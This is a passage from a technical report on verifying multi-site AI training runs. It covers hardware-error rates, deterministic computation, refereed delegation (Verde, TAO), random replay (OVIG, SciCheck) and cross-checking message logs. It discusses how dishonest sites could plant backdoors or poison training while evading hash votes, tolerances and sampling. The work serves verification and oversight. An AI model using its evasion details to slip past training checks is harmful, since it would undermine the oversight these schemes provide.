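At the rate Lei and colleagues measured, about 190 GPU-hours of work has a 0.0001 chance of corruption. That is 70 seconds of work on 10,000 GPUs. A site of that size might need only a second to apply the average and hash the weights, which would lower $p$ from 0.0001 to about 0.0000014 and the chance of a false alarm during the run to 1%.

A whole local round is far more likely to be corrupted. If it takes 10,000 GPUs an hour, the chance is about 0.5%, and the seven sites would have around 36 corrupted rounds over the run. Comparing weight hashes would reveal almost none of these, just as it would not reveal site 3's false update at synchronisation 200. The corruption would be found only if somebody repeated the round. If other sites repeated a random 5% of rounds, faulty chips alone would cause three or four mismatches.

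These conversions are rough. They treat every GPU-hour as equally risky, whereas Lei and colleagues found that corruption depends on the operation and the size of the numbers in it. Errors also cluster, because a defective GPU tends to fail repeatedly. One faulty GPU in their study flipped a single bit in memory without triggering the memory's error correction. If that happened to site 7's stored weights, its hash would probably differ at synchronisation 500 and at every later one until the site loaded a correct copy, and a verifier should count all those mismatches as one event.

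Random errors at honest sites do little harm to the vote itself. They almost never produce the same wrong hash twice, so they take votes away from the correct hash without adding any to a dishonest site's false one. A shared software bug is more dangerous because it can give several honest sites the same wrong hash.

### What a mismatch shows about honesty

False alarms do much more harm when the verifier wants to accuse somebody. Suppose the verifier initially put the chance of cheating somewhere in the run at 1%, and that cheating always causes a mismatch. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of cheating given a mismatch.

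| Chance that an honest report is wrong | Chance of a false alarm during the run | Probability of cheating after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 50% | 2% |
| 0.00001 | 7% | 13% |
| 0.000001 | 0.7% | 59% |

The 1% starting figure is invented, but any low figure gives the same pattern. At $p=0.0001$, a mismatch justifies little more than asking the operator about it. If honest errors were a hundred times rarer, the same mismatch would be fairly strong evidence.

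Even the last row is probably too generous for weight hashes, because a site that trained on undeclared data can still report the same hash as everyone else. A single odd weight hash like site 7's therefore points more towards a fault than a lie. But if site 3 used undeclared data, repeating the round with the declared data will almost certainly give a different result.

The operator may reply that a chip failed. The verifier can ask for the chip and rerun the disputed computation on it, and if the error returns, the explanation is plausible. In Lei and colleagues' data, all the incidents recurred on the same GPUs, after seconds to days. But an honest operator's chip may fail only once in 100 million attempts, so the error may not return when the verifier tests it, and a dishonest operator could keep a defective GPU to use as an excuse. Further mismatches after the operator replaces the hardware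 would be more suspicious, though a software bug could still explain them.

Even engineers with full access can misidentify the cause of a fault, and a verifier who has only hashes has much less evidence to work with. Zheng and colleagues describe engineers who spent days or weeks looking for software bugs when the cause was a defective GPU. Lei and colleagues had the opposite case, in which a bug in the training software set off their hardware alarm.

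### Checking the hardware before signing

A site can reduce its own false alarms by checking its work before it signs. Lei and colleagues' system runs quick checks during training and repeats any suspicious-looking computation in idle moments. The system slowed training by 0.86%. As the operator removed faulty GPUs, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second.

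Watching the training loss is not enough to catch computing errors. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into different parts of small language models. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words the model attends to, hardly moved the loss at first but changed the final loss the most. Their remedy computes the queries and keys twice and uses lighter checks elsewhere, which adds 1.65% to 6.76% to running time.

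Zheng and colleagues' SDCHunter resembles the verifier's vote on hashes. When a training job behaves oddly, SDCHunter splits the machines into two groups, gives both the same data, and compares hashes of the results that pass between parts of the model. If the hashes differ, a third group on spare machines breaks the tie. The system has found 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance. It assumes that defects are rare and independent, which is reasonable for broken chips but not for sites that may be colluding.

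### Making the computation repeatable

Deterministic kernels avoid the rounding differences by always adding in the same order. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much deterministic kernels slowed the training of a Llama model with seven billion weights divided among eight H100 GPUs. The slowdown was 1.6% on sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% on 4,096 and 8.2% on 8,192. Matrix multiplications accounted for about 0.8 percentage points of it, and most of the rest came from the backward pass of attention, which computes its gradients.

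Tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs in one server share each large matrix multiplication and then add up their partial results, is harder to make deterministic. For messages above 128 megabytes, the fastest method of adding them gave varying results, and the two deterministic alternatives lost 64% and 89% of the bandwidth. It is unclear how much this would slow a whole training step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the alternative with the 64% loss could add 6–10%, but they expect little effect in practice because GPUs can communicate and compute at the same time. They propose a custom routine to avoid the loss. All-reduce between two servers was already deterministic in their tests, which is encouraging for links between sites.

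Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance report a far smaller slowdown, with step time differing by less than 0.01% after engineers rewrote some kernels by hand and locked the order of communication. The two groups used different models and software, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a developer willing to write its own kernels can apparently make training deterministic with very little slowdown.

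Deterministic kernels don't make different types of GPU produce the same results, and reproducing a result exactly also requires the same software and communication layout. In the running example, site 4 could reproduce site 3's round only if operator B could closely match operator A's set-up. If operator C used another type of GPU, its sites couldn't reproduce the round at all.

RepOps, short for Reproducible Operators, is meant to remove this restriction. Gensyn's *Verde* describes it as a library that fixes the order of floating-point operations, so that a matrix multiplication gives the same bits on any supported device. Gensyn runs a market for computing power and needs identical results for Verde, its procedure for settling disputes between untrusted machines. RepOps is probably somewhat slower than normal software because the fixed order prevents it from dividing the work to suit each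 GPU. The chips must also round each operation in the same way.

### Logging how the trainer rounded

Computing with extra digits and rounding them off before hashing removes the differences in almost all numbers, but not every one. Suppose two GPUs' results differ by a millionth of the gap between neighbouring rounded values. About one number in a million will then lie so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU rounds it up and the other rounds it down. In a model with 12 billion weights, that is about 12,000 numbers, and a single one is enough to change the hash.

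Srivastava and colleagues solved this by having the trainer log its rounding. The trainer computes in 64 bits and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the network. If a result lies close to a rounding boundary, the trainer records whether it rounded up or down. An auditor who later repeats the training copies that choice whenever its own result falls on the other side of the boundary. The log entries for all other results indicate that the auditor should round normally.

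The tests used ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. For every pairing of three GPU types, the auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly, but rounding without the log failed. The method took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. After compression, the log still took up 20 megabytes per training step for GPT-2 and 96 for ResNet-50. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the log's entries per step, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

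The log also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. If the trainer knows the auditor's type of GPU, it can find the $n$ results that the two could round differently and choose among $2^n$ possible models. Srivastava and colleagues consider the danger small, because these models all come from the declared data and settings and differ only in rounding. They are probably right about a trainer who wants to plant a particular backdoor. But with 20 choices per step, $n$ grows quickly, and their analysis leaves open what a trainer could achieve by choosing cleverly.

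They also left distributed training to future work. Later designs seem to favour removing the nondeterminism over logging it, as RepOps and the system by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do. A log would also keep the seven sites' results from being fully independent, because one site would have to write it and the others would copy its choices.

### Hashing a projection of the weights

Liu and Sharma address a different problem, the cost of committing to the weights after every step. Their method multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed, narrower matrix $Q$ and hashes the much smaller product:

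$$r = \theta Q, \qquad Q^{\top}Q = I.$$

The condition on the right means that the columns of $Q$ have length one and are mutually perpendicular. Many different weight matrices give the same $r$, so a cheat could in principle change $\theta$ without changing the hash. Liu and Sharma prove that, for a random $Q$, such a change must alter many weights. This makes a random check of individual weights more likely to find it. The system repeats about 1% of training steps and compares the sketch, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.

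For a model with two billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. In tests on a smaller model, the system detected almost all random changes to the weights and almost all changes to the training data on the scale that other researchers have found sufficient to poison a model. Liu and Sharma then tried to retrain a model with 100 million weights so that it behaved differently on chosen text but kept the same projection, and the projection exposed every attempt they report.

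This doesn't make different kinds of machines produce the same hash. The system hashes the projection, so a rounding difference still changes the result, and it relies on repeating each step exactly. It also repeats the steps on the trainer's own computers, inside an obfuscated program that Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot alter or imitate. That assumption may be acceptable for a research leaderboard, their intended use, but it is a strong one when the trainer is a state. The hashes also include secrets specific to each session, so two sites with equal weights would presumably produce different certificates. To let a verifier compare their weights, the sites would have to publish an ordinary weight hash as well.

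Sites could also send the projection without hashing it. A small change in the weights makes only a small change in $r$, so a verifier could compare two projections and allow for rounding differences. However, this would reveal some information about the operator's weights.

### Psyche's comparison within a tolerance

The Psyche network trains models on computers that different people contribute over the internet, and its developers plan to allow for rounding in this way. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains why they don't simply compare hashes. The contributed machines are of many types, and each compresses its update heavily and shares only the strongest components. Because the machines never average their full updates, their copies of the model always differ slightly, so a vote on weight hashes would flag every honest participant.

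Psyche has witnesses, but they certify only that a result arrived, not that it was correct. Each witness records the results it receives in a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at zero. Several hash functions map each result to positions in the row, and the witness sets those bits to one. If all of a result's bits are one, the witness almost certainly recorded it, and if any is still zero, it did not. According to LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, training pauses if too few witnesses remain.

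To check correctness, the developers want several machines to repeat the same work and to accept results that are similar enough. They propose three measures:

- the Jaccard index, the share of elements that two results have in common, which misses changes in their order
- the Manhattan distance, the total difference between the values, which doesn't show where the differences lie
- the Hamming distance, the number of positions that differ, which ignores how large each difference is

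An attacker would have to satisfy all three at once. The developers would set the limits by measuring how much honest machines normally differ. Nous Research calls a practical implementation "still an open problem".

Psyche's first large run was a test with a model of 40 billion weights. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes it as the largest distributed pre-training run up to then. The run showed that this kind of training works over ordinary internet connections, but it is little evidence of whether the similarity checks would stop a determined cheater, because the developers planned to begin with approved participants only.

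### What a tolerance costs

If the limits are too strict, honest machines fail the check, and if they are too loose, an attacker's changes can pass it. Small deviations can also add up. Suppose the tolerance lets a site shift a number by $\varepsilon$ in each round. Honest rounding errors point in random directions and partly cancel, so even errors of that size would typically add up to only about $\sqrt{1000}\,\varepsilon$, or 32$\varepsilon$, over 1,000 rounds. A dishonest site can push in the same direction every time and reach 1,000$\varepsilon$. This calculation ignores how the rest of the training responds to the shift. Nous Research says that only experiments can show how far an attacker could steer a model this way. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies that forged evidence for proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme that allowed for rounding errors when comparing saved weights.

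A tolerance also breaks the logic of counting votes. With hashes, if site 1 matches site 3 and site 3 matches site 6, then site 1 matches site 6. "Close enough" doesn't carry over in this way. Suppose the seven sites each report one number, honest reports always lie within 0.05 of each other, and at most two sites are faulty:

| Sites | Reported value |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 1.04 |
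| 6 and 7 | 1.08 |

Sites 1 to 5 agree with one another within the tolerance, and so do sites 3 to 7. Either group of five could be the honest one, but sites 1 and 2 can't both be honest if sites 6 and 7 are. The verifier can't tell which pair to blame. This couldn't happen with exact hashes, because once five sites share a hash, only two are left that could report a different one.

The verifier could take the median, 1.04, as a reasonable value, but couldn't tell from it who was at fault. To find out, the verifier could compare every report with a single reference value, if the tolerance covers the normal differences between honest machines. Someone the verifier trusts would have to compute that reference.

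## Settling a disagreement by recomputation

A verifier is unlikely to know a trusted party with enough computers to repeat a whole training round, but it may not need one. When two sites disagree about the result of thousands of training steps, a referee can make them show where their results first differ, then repeat only that step to settle the disagreement. This works with just one honest site, even if all the others contradict it, whereas a vote requires the honest sites to outnumber the dishonest ones.

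### Refereed delegation

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum considered a client with a weak computer who gives the same calculation to several cloud servers. Their protocol guarantees the client the correct answer if at least one server is honest. They named the approach refereed delegation in *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (2011). The referee may be the client, and in our setting it could be the verifier or somebody the verifier appoints.

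The guarantee holds only if everyone agrees on the program and its inputs, honest servers produce exactly the same bits, and the hash function is collision-resistant. The referee must also be able to run one step of the program, and the honest server must keep answering until the dispute is over. If every server is dishonest, the referee may accept a false result.

A referee therefore needs only $f+1$ copies of a computation. For $f=2$ that is three copies, while a vote needs five. The coordinator in Hofmeister and colleagues' scheme can also work with three, but only by splitting a sum into independent parts. Refereed delegation also works when each step depends on the one before, as in a DiLoCo round.

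### Finding the disputed step

Suppose site 4 repeats one of site 3's local rounds, and the round has 1,024 steps so that it halves evenly. Both sites start from the same committed weights, optimizer state and data, but they report different hashes for the end of the round. The referee asks both for the hash of their state after step 512. If the hashes match, the sites first diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. The referee then repeats this on the half where they diverged. If the sites first diverged at step 701, the search runs as follows.

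| Round | Referee asks about the state after step | Answers | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Equal | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Different | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Equal | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | Different | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Equal | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Equal | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Equal | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | Equal | 701–704 |
| 9 | 702 | Different | 701–702 |
| 10 | 701 | Different | 701 |

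The referee now asks for the full state after step 700, checks it against the hash that both sites gave, runs step 701 and compares the result with each site's claim. This takes about a thousandth of the work in the training round. Searching through a million steps would take 20 search rounds instead of ten.

Whatever a dishonest site answers, the two sites always agree about the start of the remaining interval and disagree about its end. If site 4 is honest, all its answers are true, so the state both sites reported after step 700 is correct and site 3 must have given the false result for step 701. Signed answers let the referee prove this to others.

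If the sites have a day to answer each question, as in the agreement protocols above, ten rounds take ten days. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) includes a version that needs only one round of messages, but it covers only calculations that split into many short parallel parts. That version doesn't suit training, which is a long chain of steps.

### Verde's search inside a training step

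Verde, the dispute procedure from Gensyn, adapts this search to neural networks. It gives the same guarantee: if one of the machines that trained the model is honest, the referee accepts that machine's result. If the machines report more than two different results, the referee can settle the disputes in pairs, as in a tournament.

The basic search assumes that a site can produce the hash of its state after any step, but hashing the full state after every step is slow. On an ordinary processor, Gensyn needed about 2.5 seconds per hash for a model with one billion weights and 15 seconds for one with eight billion. At that rate, hashing the larger model's state after each of 1,024 steps would take more than four hours.

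In Verde, each site therefore saves only a limited number of checkpoints, $c$, during training. When a dispute arises, both sites send the hashes of all their checkpoints at once, and the referee finds the first pair that differs. The sites rerun only the segment before that checkpoint, saving $c$ more closely spaced checkpoints within it, and repeat this until a single step remains. The share of the original run that each site has to repeat is at most

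$$\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{c^2}+\frac{1}{c^3}+\dots=\frac{1}{c-1}.$$

With $c=20$ this is just over 5%, and storing the weights of the eight-billion-parameter model takes a few hundred gigabytes. With $c=100$ it is about 1%, but storage rises to a few terabytes. The storage figures leave out the Adam optimizer's state, which is twice as large as the weights. In the example with 1,024 steps, 32 checkpoints would reduce the ten rounds to two, and each site would repeat only 32 steps.

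Recomputing even one step of a large model is a lot of work for a referee, so Verde continues the search inside the step. The step is a fixed sequence of operators, such as matrix multiplications, covering the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer's update. For each operator, a site records the operation, where its inputs came from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The hash of a checkpoint is the Merkle root of all these records for the latest step, so a site can't change its account of the step when the search moves on to operators.

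The referee finds the first record on which the sites differ. What it does next depends on the difference:

- If the sites claim to have run different operations, the referee looks up the right one in the declared program.
- If they used different inputs, the referee checks which input belongs to the agreed checkpoint or to the earlier operator that produced it. A membership path is enough for this.
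- If only the outputs differ, the referee runs that one operator.

Gensyn estimates that this needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If an operator is still too large, the referee can split it further, for example by dividing a large matrix multiplication into many small ones.

The referee does little computation, but at least two sites have to do the whole computation, and RepOps, the library that makes their results match on different GPUs, slows it down. Training a Llama model with one billion weights took 67% longer on one A100 GPU and 374% longer on an older T4. Fine-tuning the model with eight billion weights took 126% longer on an A100 with more memory. By comparison, Gensyn estimates that cryptographic proofs of the whole computation take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original. The zero-knowledge design that lists OP-12 avoids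 most of that extra computation by proving only a random selection of steps.

RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic on one GPU per site, with multi-GPU training left for future work, so it can't be used for a frontier run. But the dispute procedure works with any software that produces matching bits. If two sites have the same hardware, deterministic kernels like ByteDance's could probably replace RepOps with very little slowdown.

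The assumption that one site is honest is harder to meet. Gensyn warns against using machines that might collude or share faults, such as those in the same data centre. Operator A's sites 1 and 2 could therefore expose a broken chip at site 3, but not a lie that A had ordered.

### Settling the mismatch at site 7

Refereed delegation suits the mismatch at synchronisation 500 well, because all seven sites have already done the computation in dispute. Each applied an averaged update to weights that matched at synchronisation 499. The following procedure uses the same search, but it isn't in any of the papers.

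Suppose the model has 12 billion weights and each reported hash is the Merkle root of a million chunks. The referee asks sites 6 and 7 for the two hashes just below their roots, follows a branch where they differ, and repeats the question at each level. After 20 rounds, the referee reaches one disputed chunk of 12,000 weights. If all seven sites logged matching Merkle roots for the averaged update and for the outer optimizer's memory, site 6 or site 7 can supply the corresponding chunks of the old weights, the update and the memory, with membership paths to prove they are the right ones. The outer optimizer treats each weight separately, so the referee can recompute the 12,000 weights on a laptop.

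If the result matches site 6's, site 7 made an error, and the referee knows this without assuming anything about $f$. The referee could even find that site 7 was right and the other six were wrong. But if the sites logged different averages, they didn't start from the same inputs, and the referee has to look at how the averages reached them. Recomputation also can't show whether site 7's error was deliberate.

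### Disputes between machines that round differently

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) adapts the search to machines whose results don't match exactly. A provider runs a model and commits to the output. A challenger who gets a noticeably different output starts a dispute. In each round, the provider splits the disputed part of the network into pieces, and the challenger picks the first piece whose output differs by more than a set limit. This continues until one operator remains.

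At that point, a referee can no longer just check whether the bits match. Yao and colleagues offer two tests. The first calculates the largest error that correct rounding could cause in that operator. An honest provider always passes, but the limit is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the errors Yao and colleagues measured, and up to 2.4% of attacks on a model with eight billion weights got through. The second uses limits measured on several types of GPU, and it rejected every attack without rejecting any honest results. However, a small committee has to apply those limits, and most of its members have to be honest.

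Tolerating rounding differences therefore brings back the need for an honest majority, which refereed delegation was meant to avoid. The committee votes on only one operator, which takes much less computation than voting on a whole computation, and its members can have much smaller machines than the provider. The tests also used finished models. In training, small differences carry over from step to step, so the results of two honest sites may diverge before any dispute begins.

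### Random replay when nobody objects

A dispute can start only if someone else has done the same computation and got a different result. Nobody repeated site 3's round before synchronisation 200, so nobody could contradict its false update. Instead of waiting for a dispute, the verifier or someone it trusts can replay randomly chosen segments of the run from the site's saved states.

Suppose a site commits to $N$ segments, $k$ of which are false, and the verifier replays $m$ of them. If a replay always exposes a false segment, the chance of finding at least one is

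$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^m.$$

The formula allows the same segment to be drawn twice, so a verifier that never repeats a segment has slightly better chances. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 samples have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues use the same kind of sampling to check files on a remote server, and calculate that 460 samples detect a 1% loss with more than 99% probability. The number of samples needed depends on the share of segments that are false, not on the length of the run. Sampling therefore suits very long runs, but it works much less well when only a few segments are false.

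| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 samples find one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 3% |

To have a 95% chance of finding one false segment among 10,000, the verifier would have to replay 9,500 of them. Changing the segment length doesn't help, because if only one step is false, the chance of finding it equals the share of the run that the verifier replays.

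How serious this is depends on what the verifier wants to find. If a site takes 5% of its computing time away from the declared run and invents the missing results, 59 samples have a 95% chance of exposing it. A site with undeclared spare chips wouldn't have to invent anything, and replay wouldn't reveal its other work. Planting a backdoor may take far fewer false steps, which sampling is more likely to miss. *SciCheck* acknowledges this weakness and reports that the chance of drawing one particular segment in its tests was between 1.5% and 12%.

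### Drawing the sample after the commitments

A site that knows which segments the verifier will replay can compute those honestly and invent the rest. Each site therefore has to commit to every segment before anyone draws the sample. The sample must also depend on something the site can't control. If it depended only on the commitments, a dishonest site could try many slightly different commitments until the sample missed its false segments. *OVIG* avoids this by combining the commitments with a random number that becomes public only after the site has committed, such as the hash of a later blockchain block.

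Rival governments can produce a random number without a blockchain. Each sends the others a hash of a secret random number, and they reveal the numbers only after all the hashes have arrived. They then combine the numbers, and the result is random if at least one government chose honestly. A government that dislikes the result could still refuse to reveal its number, so they need a penalty for refusing.

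If the verifier waits until the end of the run to choose which segments to check, the trainer must keep every saved state until then. In *SciCheck*, the trainer instead commits to the segments from one pass through the data at a time, learns which ones the verifier wants, and deletes the others. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the verifier always draws ten segments per run, the trainer can invent everything after the tenth draw without any risk. The verifier could prevent this by drawing every segment independently with the same small probability, so that the trainer couldn't use earlier draws to predict later ones.

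The segments must also form one continuous run. *SciCheck* notes that its protocol doesn't yet require this, so a trainer could commit to segments from an honest run and submit a different model. In *OVIG*, each segment starts from the committed state where the previous one ended. The first must start from the declared model, and the last must end with the submitted one. Comparing hashes is enough to check these links.

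### Participants who check one another

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) still describes the closest worked-out system to a group of sites checking one another. Participants broadcast hashes of their gradients, and randomly chosen validators recompute other participants' work. The details matter for a verifier because they cover averaging and false accusations as well as false gradients.

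Each participant cuts its gradient into as many slices as there are participants and broadcasts a hash of each slice. It then sends each slice to the participant responsible for averaging it. The recipient checks the slice against the hash, so nobody can commit to one gradient and send another. A rule called CenteredClip reduces the damage from each false gradient by limiting how far any single gradient can pull the average. The random checks limit how many false gradients a participant can send before somebody catches it.

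The participants also test the averaging without exchanging full gradients again. For an ordinary average $\hat g$ of the gradients $g_i$, the differences $g_i-\hat g$ always add up to zero. So for any direction $z$,

$$\sum_i \langle z,\, g_i-\hat g\rangle = 0.$$

Each participant computes and broadcasts its own term, a single number. If $\hat g$ is wrong and $z$ is random, the honest terms will almost certainly not add up to zero. The system uses a version of this equation adjusted for the clipping. Everyone learns $z$ only after the averages are committed, because otherwise a liar could choose an error that doesn't show up in the direction of $z$. Colluding participants can send false numbers to hide a wrong average, but a later random check may expose them.

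After an accusation, the participants ban whichever party the recomputed gradient shows to be wrong, the accuser or the accused. Some violations, such as refusing to send a slice, leave no evidence that others can check. In that case, a participant can demand another's removal, but only by leaving too. If two of seven sites are dishonest and one of them uses this rule to remove an honest site, one of the remaining five is dishonest, so the dishonest share falls from 29% to 20%. Such a removal never increases the dishonest share as long as fewer than half of the sites are dishonest.

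In one set of experiments, 7 of 16 participants were malicious and attacked together from step 1,000 while training an image-recognition network. The system usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With two validators per step, which took an eighth of the total computing power, the model recovered from every attack tested. The network was tiny by current standards, but a language model also recovered in a test with 7 malicious machines out of 16.

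These results depend on the attackers attacking repeatedly. A site that sent one false gradient and then behaved well would probably remain in the group. The system also needs an honest majority and a public dataset, which competing operators are unlikely to rely on for a frontier model.

### Two schemes from 2026

*OVIG* and *SciCheck* both replay random segments and tolerate rounding differences, but they ask the verifier to trust different people.

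*OVIG* is meant for a company that pays somebody else to fine-tune a model. A committee replays the chosen segments. Each member computes two gradients on the same batch, one at the weights its own replay reached and one at the weights the trainer committed to, and checks whether they differ by more than normal variation between GPUs would explain. The scheme compares gradients because clipping and scaling can make a deviation hard to see in the weights. In tests, the committee's check rejected every segment in which the trainer had left out a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, secretly lowered the precision or altered the data. An attacker who knew the check's limits and stayed within them could not change any of the targeted predictions. Without limits, the attack changed 86% of them in a language model with four billion weights. An older check on the distance between the weights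 missed every attack when segments were 2,000 steps long.

The success rate of 0% applies only to segments that the committee replays. For the others, *OVIG* relies on a deposit that the trainer loses if a replay fails. Let $p$ be the chance of detection, $\eta$ the chance that an honest trainer fails, $S$ the cost that cheating saves, $V$ any other benefit from cheating and $R$ the payment for the job. The deposit has to exceed

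$$\frac{S+(1-p)V}{p-\eta}-R.$$

In the paper's example, the deposit is about $500 if the committee replays 5% of the run. But if a company or state would gain $100 million from one false segment, the deposit would have to exceed $2.1 billion, with $p=5\%$ and $\eta=0.5\%$ and leaving out $S$ and $R$. A deposit of any size may fail to deter a government that sees a military advantage in cheating.

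*SciCheck* is meant for scientists who check each other's results. The verifying scientist first trains a model of the same design, then looks for unusual gradient statistics in the submitted run and replays ten random segments. The statistics couldn't expose invented results that imitated genuine ones, so detection depended mostly on the replay. When a tenth of each run was invented, 31% to 47% of runs still passed, roughly as the sampling formula predicts. Replaying 29 segments instead of 10 should reduce this to 5%.

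In one case, a trainer computed 35 of the 50 steps in a segment and invented the rest. The verifier replayed the segment but still accepted it, because the rounding tolerance for that network was so loose.

| | *OVIG* | *SciCheck* |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to be honest | Most of the committee, and whoever sets the limits | The one verifying scientist |
| What deters cheating | Loss of a deposit | Rejection of the result |
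| Models in the tests | Up to four billion weights, mostly with only a small part in training | At most 500,000 weights |
| Honest work rejected | At most 0.43% of steps, before widening the limits threefold | 0–4.4% of runs |
| Invented or altered work accepted | None in replayed segments | 31–47% of runs with a tenth invented, none with half invented |
| Cost of checking | 14.3% of the training cost, with five members replaying 5% of the run | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining |

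*OVIG* is the more useful approach for training at several sites because it doesn't require the verifier to train anything from the beginning. Saving a state every 2,000 steps instead of every step also reduced its storage from 90 terabytes to less than 50 gigabytes, but that was for fine-tuning 25 million weights. A site that trains all the weights of a frontier model has to store far more.

### When the data are missing

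A round can be replayed only if the data behind its commitment still exist. For each round, the site has to keep the starting weights and optimizer state and the batches it used. With 12 billion weights, the Adam optimizer and 32-bit numbers, the weights and optimizer state take up 144 gigabytes per round, or 144 terabytes for 1,000 rounds. With 405 billion weights, 1,000 rounds take up almost five petabytes per site. Storing this much is expensive but possible for a company that owns large data centres.

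In the running example, all seven sites held the same weights at the start of site 3's round, so if site 3 loses its copy, site 4 can supply another, which can be checked against the hash. Only site 3 holds its optimizer state and training data. It could reconstruct a lost optimizer state by replaying the previous round, but nobody can reconstruct lost training data from a hash.

The verifier should therefore check during the run that the data still exist. The method by Ateniese and colleagues lets a server prove that it holds randomly chosen blocks of a file without sending them. The question and the answer are each slightly longer than a thousand bits. Random checks miss small losses, so the method also adds error-correcting data that can repair them. The checks will probably find any loss too large to repair.

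In that method, the owner of the file adds a tag to each block before handing the file over. The verifier never owned site 3's data, and if site 3 made the tags itself, it would hold the key needed to forge them. A simpler solution is for the verifier to ask for random chunks with their Merkle paths. This reveals a few chunks of training data, which may be acceptable. This check shows only that the site still has the data it committed to, not that it trained on it.

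### When the data are secret

Refereed delegation and random replay reveal data to different parties. In refereed delegation, the referee sees mostly hashes during a dispute and then the inputs of one operator, but the second site must already have had everything needed to repeat the round. Random replay doesn't use a second site, but the verifier needs the complete state and data for every segment it checks.

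None of these schemes keeps a secret model private during a dispute. Verde's referee has the initial weights and the training data, Yao and colleagues assume open weights, and *OVIG* states that it provides no privacy during a dispute. The most practical answer may be the data centre mentioned earlier, which both sides trust. The verifier's software would replay segments there, and only the verdict would leave the building. An operator would also want to limit the number of disputes, because a rival could otherwise collect the model piece by piece through repeated objections.

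### When a site refuses

A site may also simply not answer. The schemes respond to this very differently.

| Scheme | Response to a site that withholds data or answers |
|---|---|
| Verde (Gensyn) | Leaves payment for taking part in disputes to future work |
| Yao and colleagues | Whoever misses a deadline loses that round of the dispute |
| *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* | A participant can have the silent one removed, but has to leave as well |
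| Ateniese and colleagues | No answer counts as lost data |
| *OVIG* | Assumes that the trainer keeps the data and hands them over |
| *SciCheck* | Assumes that the trainer supplies the chosen segments |

A verifier should probably count a refusal as a failed check, because otherwise a dishonest site would refuse whenever the draw hit a false segment. A refusal doesn't prove cheating, since disks fail and a court may order a company to delete personal data. The operators should agree before the run on how much missing data is acceptable. One missing segment in 300 samples may be an accident, but 20 would need a convincing explanation.

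If site 3 says it sent the data and the referee says nothing arrived, an outsider can't tell who is lying. The protocol in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* removes both parties. That may work among volunteers, but a treaty body acting as referee can hardly remove itself. The site could instead send small answers, such as hashes, to several verifiers at once. If the data consists of secret weights, an inspector may have to collect it in person and sign for it.

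A site that answers every request can still cheat in a way that replay won't reveal. In round 200, for example, site 3 could compute its update honestly and commit to it, but send the other sites a different one. The verifier would replay the round and get the update that site 3 committed to. To find the false update, somebody has to compare the commitment with what the other sites received.

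## Checking one site's log against another's

Site 3 can't control what the other sites record. If it commits to an honest update in round 200 but sends site 5 a false one, the two sites' logs will contain different hashes for what should be the same update, and the verifier can find the conflict without repeating any training. Sites that do entirely different work can still check each other this way, as long as they exchange messages.

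### Matching sent and received messages

Suppose the sites average their updates with a butterfly all-reduce, in which each site averages one slice of the update for all the sites. Before the exchange, site 3 commits to the Merkle root of its update, with one branch per slice. It then sends slice 5 to site 5, with a signature covering the slice's hash, the round number and both sites' names. Site 5 hashes the slice it received and checks the hash against the signature. If they match, site 5 logs the message and returns a signed acknowledgement of the same hash.

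If site 3 sent site 5 a false slice, it has signed two conflicting statements. The verifier holds the signed root, and site 5 holds site 3's signature on the hash of the false slice. The verifier asks site 3 for the membership path of slice 5 and compares the hash committed under the root with the one site 3 signed for site 5. Site 5 can't frame site 3 by logging a different slice, because it would need site 3's signature on that slice's hash. Site 5's acknowledgement protects site 3 by preventing site 5 from denying that it received the slice.

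The averaged slices travel back in the same way. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* has each participant broadcast a hash of the slice it averaged, so that it can't return different averages to different recipients. With seven sites, one synchronisation takes 84 messages, and the senders' and receivers' hashes total about 5 kilobytes.

If site 3 commits to the false update from the start, every hash matches, so the verifier still needs replay to expose it.

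### How PeerReview works

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built PeerReview, a complete system based on this kind of matching, for networks whose machines have different owners. They tried it on a file server, a peer-to-peer email service and a system for distributing data to many recipients.

Each machine keeps a hash-chained log. Entry $k$ has a number $s_k$, a type $t_k$ such as "sent" or "received", and a content $c_k$, and its hash is

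$$h_k = H\left(h_{k-1} \,\|\, s_k \,\|\, t_k \,\|\, H(c_k)\right).$$

An authenticator is a machine's signature on the pair $(s_k, h_k)$. It commits the machine to entry $k$ and all earlier entries. If site 3 sends a message to site 5, the two sites do the following.

1. Site 3 logs the message as sent. It attaches the previous hash in its log, the number of the new entry and its authenticator for that entry.
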